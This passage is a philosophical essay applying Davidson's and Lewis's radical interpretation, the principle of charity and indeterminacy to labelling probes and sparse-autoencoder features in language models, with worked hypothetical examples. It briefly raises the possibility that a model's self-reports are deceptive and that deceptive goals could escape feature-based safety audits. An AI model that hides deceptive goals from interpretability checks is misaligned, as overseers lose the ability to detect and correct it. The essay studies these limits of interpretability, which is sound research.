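If a probe's training examples fit both "correct" and "the engineer would think it correct", researchers can't determine which label is right by adding more examples of the same kind. Philosophers of language have long studied a similar problem. Someone interpreting an unfamiliar language can always explain the same remarks in several ways, by giving the words different meanings or the speaker different beliefs. The best-known solution is the principle of charity, under which an interpreter should prefer the interpretation that makes the speaker largely right, or at least reasonable.

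### Radical interpretation

W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "rabbit", then points to other things and sees whether the speaker agrees.

Donald Davidson developed this into what he called radical interpretation, in which the interpreter doesn't know what a speaker means or believes, and can observe only which sentences the speaker holds true and when. Suppose a speaker holds "Es regnet" true whenever it is raining nearby. The interpreter can conclude that the sentence means "it is raining" only if the speaker *believes* that it is raining at those times. Davidson concluded in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that the interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald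 Davidson*, charity lets the interpreter hold the beliefs steady by assuming that they are mostly sensible, and then work out the meanings. Davidson regarded this assumption as an essential part of interpretation.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, allows the interpreter far more evidence. We are to imagine a man called Karl and suppose that we know every physical fact about him, including his history and what he would do in other circumstances. We then have to solve for his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis isn't proposing a practical method. The question is how the physical facts about Karl determine what he believes. Lewis lists six constraints on the answer, and three of them are especially relevant to AI:

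- *Charity.* Karl should come out believing and desiring what he ought to.
- *Rationalization.* His beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Of the actions open to him, the one he takes should have the highest expected utility (the value of its possible results, weighted by how probable he thinks they are).
- *Manifestation.* What he is disposed to say should normally express what he believes, unless he has some reason to deceive.

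The other three concern his language. Lewis prefers to work out Karl's attitudes first, treating his speech as one more kind of behaviour, and then assign meanings to his sentences. The order also matters for chatbots, because a researcher who begins with a model's statements about itself is relying on Manifestation before checking whether the model has a reason to deceive.

Daniel Dennett's version is the *intentional stance*, in which we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really has beliefs. In one of his examples, a programmer remarks that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark helps predict the program's moves, although no part of the program contains that rule.

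Philosophers call this family of views *interpretationism*. The rival view, representationalism, is that a belief is an internal representation with the right role. Goldstein and Levinstein treat the two as the leading traditions for deciding whether language models have beliefs.

Chalmers points out that AI makes a new version of the project possible, in which the interpreter starts from a network's weights, activations and training history, rather than from behaviour as Davidson's does or from physical facts as Lewis's does. Researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a network, whereas nobody could collect all the facts about Karl. Chalmers's long-term goal is *thought logging*, an automatic record of a system's attitudes over time. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making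 that move. Lewis's constraints could help to check such a log. If it also recorded a credence of 0.9 that a different move would win, choosing the queen move would violate Rationalization, and we would have to suspect that the log was wrong or the program was irrational.

### What should charity maximise?

The simplest version of the principle of charity favours the interpretation that makes the most of the speaker's beliefs true. Lewis quotes Davidson's early aim of finding the speaker "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". The interpreter has to judge what is true and good by their own standards.

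Another version of the principle is to choose the interpretation that makes the speaker most *rational*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Davidson's interpreter tries to make the speaker's behaviour as intelligible as possible, which sometimes means attributing a false belief. If Karl takes an umbrella out on a dry day, his behaviour makes more sense if we suppose that he wrongly expects rain.

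Timothy Williamson has proposed maximising *knowledge* instead. Suppose somebody looks at a stranger's face and concludes, for no good reason, that the man is a violinist with two sisters. This is false of the stranger, but happens to be true of a man in another city. If we maximised truth, we might have to say that the belief is about the man in the other city. But nobody can learn about him by looking at the stranger, so interpreting the belief that way would add no knowledge. (Cappelen and Dever's proposal for networks also maximises knowledge, but it counts the interpreter's knowledge.)

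Lewis's own version asks which *errors* a person in Karl's position would make. We should not attribute to Karl beliefs that he has had no reason to share with us, and should attribute the mistakes that we would have made with his evidence. More exactly, there should be some method of reasoning $M$ that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his:

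$$M(E_{\text{ours}}) \approx B_{\text{ours}}, \qquad M(E_{\text{Karl}}) \approx B_{\text{Karl}}$$

A shared set of basic values should likewise lead from our beliefs to our desires, and from Karl's beliefs to Karl's desires. Lewis says "approximately" because Karl's upbringing may have changed how he reasons as well as what he has seen. For example, he may never have learned to avoid hasty generalisations. An interpreter of a network has to make a much larger allowance for such differences, since training shaped nearly everything about how the network processes its evidence.

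### Where interpreters of networks rely on charity

Davidson considered a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". We could say that the speaker uses "blue" to mean green and has a true belief about emeralds, or that "blue" means blue and the speaker is wrong about their colour. Davidson thought either interpretation was acceptable, provided the interpreter stuck to it.

An interpreter faces the same choice when a horse feature activates on a cow at night. They can change the label to "horse or cow at night", which is like changing the meaning of "blue", or keep the label "horse" and attribute a mistake to the network.

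Automated labelling chooses between interpretations without anyone having to think about the choice. If two labels do equally well on passages where a feature is inactive, the broader label that also covers the feature's exceptions scores higher, because it fits more of the feature's triggers. A trigger that a label doesn't fit is counted as a fault in the label, even if the network made a mistake. This is the crudest version of charity, which favours whichever interpretation makes the network right most often.

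Research on belief relies on charity more openly. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition requires belief-like states to be mostly right about things the model should know. Researchers who train a truth probe on correct answers go further, because they search for a state that matches those answers. Lee's second probe relied less on charity because it learned to predict the model's own verdicts, whether or not they were correct.

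### "True" or "widely believed"?

Suppose researchers train a probe to separate true statements from false ones, and it classifies 96% of 1,000 simple test statements correctly. Half of the statements are well-known truths, such as "Paris is in France", and half are falsehoods that hardly anyone believes. Because the true statements are also the widely believed ones, the label "widely believed" fits the probe exactly as well as "true".

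The researchers then add 100 common misconceptions, such as "people use only 10% of their brains", and 100 truths that most people reject. The table's last two columns show how many of the probe's answers fit each label.

| Statements | Number | Probe answers "yes" | Fit "true" | Fit "widely believed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true and widely believed | 500 | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| false and widely disbelieved | 500 | 20 | 480 | 480 |
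| false but widely believed | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| true but widely disbelieved | 100 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| all | 1,200 | 595 | 1,015 (85%) | 1,105 (92%) |

On the 200 new statements alone, "true" fits 27.5% of the answers and "widely believed" fits 72.5%. Most of this difference is not visible in the overall figure of 85% because the easy statements outnumber the hard ones by five to one.

An interpreter who maximises truth will now choose "widely believed", since it attributes fewer errors to the model. The choice is less clear on Lewis's version, because the model learned from text, and a person who had only those texts would also have believed some of the misconceptions. So the probe may have found a state that represents statements as true, in a model that is understandably wrong about brains.

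We can test this by checking the training texts. Suppose they usually present 70 of the misconceptions as facts and correct the other 30, although most people still believe those 30. If the state represents what is widely believed, it should be active on both groups. If it represents what the model takes to be true, and the model learned as a careful reader would, it should be active mainly on the first group. If the probe outputs "yes" for 66 of the 70 and 4 of the 30, then "widely believed" fits 66 + 4 = 70 of the 100 outputs, while "what a careful reader of these texts would believe" fits 66 + 26 = 92.

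This still doesn't rule out a third label, "what the texts usually assert". To distinguish that label from "taken to be true", researchers could ask the model whether each misconception is true, whether most people believe it, and whether people often write it. They would then steer the model with the probe's direction and see which answers change. If only the answer about truth changes, and the model's advice changes with it, the state is functioning as the model's own judgment of what is true. If mainly the answers about what people believe or write change, it would be a mistake to call the state a belief about brains.

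### Three objections to charity

Safety researchers often study networks to find errors, so it seems odd for them to use a principle that prefers interpretations with few errors. If they relabel the horse feature "horse or cow at night", its activations on cows at night no longer count as errors, even though the network hasn't changed.

Davidson and Lewis can both reply that their versions of charity allow mistakes that make sense given what the speaker had to go on, rather than requiring the fewest possible errors. We also need some agreement before we can identify a mistake at all. If a feature were equally active on horses, teapots and tax forms, we would have no reason to call the last two mistakes about horses. These replies work well for mistakes that people would also make, such as repeating a popular myth, but they are less helpful for mistakes that no person would make, and networks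 make many of those. As a precaution, researchers can report how many errors each candidate label implies, so that choosing a label doesn't conceal them.

Another objection is that charity makes networks look too much like us, because the interpreter decides what counts as reasonable. In 2019, Ilyas and others showed that image classifiers use patterns that people can't see but that help predict the right answer on ordinary photographs. Someone who interpreted such a classifier in terms of ears and tails might dismiss its responses to those patterns as errors.

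Lewis anticipates the complaint that charity relies on the interpreter's own opinion, and answers, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that no explanation of a network is free of human theory. Whether an explanation is good depends on the concepts its audience already has and what they want to do with it. But the interpreter's concepts can change. Researchers who studied the Othello network first labeled the discs "black" and "white", then found that "mine" and "yours" worked better. Chalmers expects that some of a system's propositions may have no equivalent in our language, so a thought log would need new notation.

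Charity also seems to presuppose a single agent. Lewis's constraints give Karl one set of beliefs and desires, coherent enough for us to compare the expected utilities of his options. But a language model can write as a doctor, a conspiracy theorist and a helpful assistant, and a single feature isn't an agent.

Lewis would reply that the constraints can fail. Something counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less conforms to them, so Karl might turn out to have no beliefs. An interpreter can therefore test whether the constraints hold for a whole model or for one character in one conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly ask whether what chatbots write is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it. For simpler systems, Chalmers suggests looser notions than belief and desire. Without deciding whether a thermostat has a mind, we can say that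 it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70.

The interpretation can depend on which kind we take the system to belong to. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admits that he stated the problem too individualistically, as though Karl, the person being interpreted, were the only one of his kind. Karl's kind is fairly clearly human beings, but a chatbot's might be its exact copies, all models with the same design, or everything that answers questions for the public. A state that is typical of one of these groups could be unusual in another.

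### Can two interpretations both be right?

Whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of a rabbit. A translator who took "Gavagai" to mean "undetached rabbit part" could therefore adjust the rest of the translation to fit everything the speaker ever does. Quine concluded that there is no fact, not even a hidden one, about which translation is correct. This is the thesis of *indeterminacy*.

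Davidson found similar cases. We could take "Rome" to refer to Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of cities in Italy. Or we could take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is true on both schemes. Davidson thought this was no more worrying than being able to measure temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, as long as we don't switch schemes partway through.

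The Golden Gate Bridge feature might represent undetached parts of the bridge rather than the bridge itself, but by this standard the ambiguity is harmless. No trigger, ablation or steering result would differ, so nobody who relied on the label would make a wrong prediction. The choice between "true" and "widely believed" is different, because further tests could distinguish them. Researchers sometimes lack the evidence to choose between two labels, but this alone doesn't show that both are right.

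Lewis separates two ways in which beliefs and desires might be indeterminate. The first is that no interpretation fits all the constraints well and several compromises are possible, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Lewis accepts that this happens. The second is that two different interpretations both fit *perfectly*, which he refuses to accept. If somebody proved that they could, Lewis would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints.

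Networks offer many cases of the first kind. The inputs that activate the pigeon feature suggest one label and its effects suggest another, so the best label depends on how much weight we give to each. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither kind of evidence is enough alone. Interpreting a state by the information it carries works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy. Interpreting it by how the system uses it works better for those ideas, but often leaves several interpretations open.

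### One activation, two lists of features

SAEs add an indeterminacy of their own, because the same activation can be the sum of different features. Suppose an SAE has three directions of length one in a two-dimensional space, with invented labels:

$$\mathbf{d}_1 = (1,0)\ \text{“France”}, \quad \mathbf{d}_2 = (0,1)\ \text{“cooking”}, \quad \mathbf{d}_3 = (-0.6,\,0.8)\ \text{“cooking outside France”}$$

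A text about a French recipe produces the activation (1, 2). We can write this in two ways:

$$(1,2) = 1\,\mathbf{d}_1 + 2\,\mathbf{d}_2 = 2.5\,\mathbf{d}_1 + 2.5\,\mathbf{d}_3$$

According to the first list, the text is about France and cooking. According to the second, it is strongly about France and just as strongly about cooking outside France. Both lists reconstruct the activation perfectly with two features each, so researchers can't choose between them by counting active features.

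The usual sparsity penalty favours the first list because its strengths add up to 3, while the other's add up to 5. But engineers penalise total strength mainly because it is easier to train on than a count of active features, and the network may not follow the same rule. Some researchers prefer the list that takes the fewest bits to write down, which is the sort of extra constraint Lewis would look for. That preference also has to be justified by how the network works, as well as by our liking for short descriptions.

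Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpreters have something definite to find, which they call the *ur-explanation*, the ideal account of how the network's learned internal structure produces its behaviour. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's own activations, layer by layer. This is a stricter test than getting the same final answer, but it doesn't settle our example, because both lists give the same activation. How later layers use the activation would be better evidence. If a later neuron responds to $\mathbf{d}_2$ in texts about any country, we have a reason to treat "cooking" as one of the network's own variables.

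### Does the whole computation consist of features?

Researchers who search for the right list of features assume that a complete list exists. According to the *strong feature hypothesis*, a network's computation consists entirely of features that people can interpret, so a long enough list of them would fully describe the network. Few researchers would defend this hypothesis explicitly, but plans to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one depend on something close to it. The evidence that networks represent many things as directions doesn't show that they represent everything this way.

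One difficulty critics have raised is that a feature's meaning may come from its place in a procedure, in which case no description of the input or the output would explain it. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might have a real and important feature that does the same job.

It is also unclear which concepts are simple enough that they should have their own feature. A network that combines three colours with three shapes needs only six features, but a larger SAE could learn nine, one for each coloured shape. The nine features would be more detailed but would hide how the network combines colour with shape.

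The most serious difficulty comes from Dennett's work on knowledge that a system has but does not explicitly store. Suppose a chess program considers thousands of continuations and chooses one move over another because it led to better positions on average. The program acts for a reason, but it may not store that reason in any single place. Some knowledge must be like this, because a system that needed an explicit rule for everything it did would also need a rule for applying each rule, and so on without end.

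A model might therefore pursue a goal without a feature for that goal, just as the chess program could tend to bring its queen out early without a rule to do so. An interpretationist would still attribute the goal if it best explained the model's behaviour. Finding a feature for deception is useful evidence, but failing to find one in a catalogue of 34 million features doesn't show that a model has no deceptive goals.

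### Is content only a gloss on the mathematics?

The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that representational content explains anything. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, sets out her argument to answer it. According to Egan, the real theory of a part of the brain specifies the mathematical function it computes, how it computes it, and which things in the environment reliably correlate with its activity. Scientists then add a *gloss*, a description of what the activity represents, to help readers see why the theory matters. For example, they might say that some cells represent faces, although "face-like shapes" or "two dots above a curved line" would fit the same activity. They choose "faces" because that's what their readers care about.

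Egan sets two conditions for content to be part of the theory itself. Scientists must use content to tell one kind of state from another, so that a change of content would change the system. Some natural relation must also fix the content, so that it doesn't depend on what is convenient to say.

Egan's argument applies easily to SAE features, since a few lists of numbers already determine when each one is active and what it adds. On her view, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" would be a helpful comment on these numbers.

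Heemskerk replies with a study of monkeys in which Le Chang and Doris Tsao described faces with 50 numbers, 25 for shape (such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes) and 25 for appearance (such as the texture of the skin). They found two kinds of face cell, one that mainly tracks shape and one that mainly tracks appearance. Both kinds compute the same function, an inner product between the 50 numbers for the face in view and the cell's own list of 50 weights. Heemskerk argues that the scientists told the two kinds apart by their content because the mathematics was the same.

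To meet Egan's second requirement, Heemskerk appeals to what the system can encode and decode. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons that receive its signal treat every rate above 50 as 50. A scientist with an electrode can tell the colours apart, but the rest of the brain can't, so the difference isn't part of the content. Under the same rule, interpreters would label a network's state only with what later layers can recover, not with everything a powerful probe can extract from it.

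Heemskerk gives up some familiar labels in the process. Chang and Tsao defined "shape" precisely enough to measure it, but they never defined "face" this way, so saying that the cells represent *faces* is still an informal interpretation. The same is true of many feature labels. For example, researchers haven't specified exactly which views, mentions and hints of the bridge the label "Golden Gate Bridge" covers.

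Egan could answer that inner products with different lists of weights are different functions. Heemskerk considers this and replies that no mathematical principle explains why the cells have the weights they do, and that to explain them we have to mention the parts of the face they correspond to. For networks, Egan's argument is somewhat stronger, because researchers can read the encoder vectors directly and tell features apart without mentioning bridges.

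But the answer also depends on what we want to explain. The numbers are enough to explain why one activation followed another. However, an explanation of why the model gives visitors correct directions to the bridge has to mention the bridge, or it leaves out what makes the directions correct. Heemskerk therefore expects content to help explain abilities that involve the outside world.

### Could some concepts be beyond us?

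All of this assumes that people could understand the right interpretation if they found it, an assumption Ayonrinde and Jaburi make explicit. Let $C_M$ be the concepts a machine uses and $C_H$ the concepts people understand. The machine's unfamiliar concepts are those in $C_M$ but not in $C_H$. People could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation. The rest are *alien concepts*, which affect what the machine does but nobody could translate into human terms.

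According to the *principle of explanatory optimism*, alien concepts are not a serious obstacle. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to the way any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. They present the principle as a conjecture on which mechanistic interpretability depends, since the field can't achieve its aims if even the weak form is false. They don't argue that the conjecture is true, and they leave open which systems belong to the class.

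Charity can't test this conjecture, because a charitable interpreter chooses among interpretations they can already state. They might not notice an alien concept, which could look like a feature with a vague label and many exceptions, or like one with no pattern. Kim and colleagues' experts found no pattern in nearly half of the features they studied. Many of those may be accidents of how the SAE divided up the activations. One of them would be a better candidate for a concept that people don't yet have if removing it reliably changed what the model did and no expert could say what its triggers had in common.
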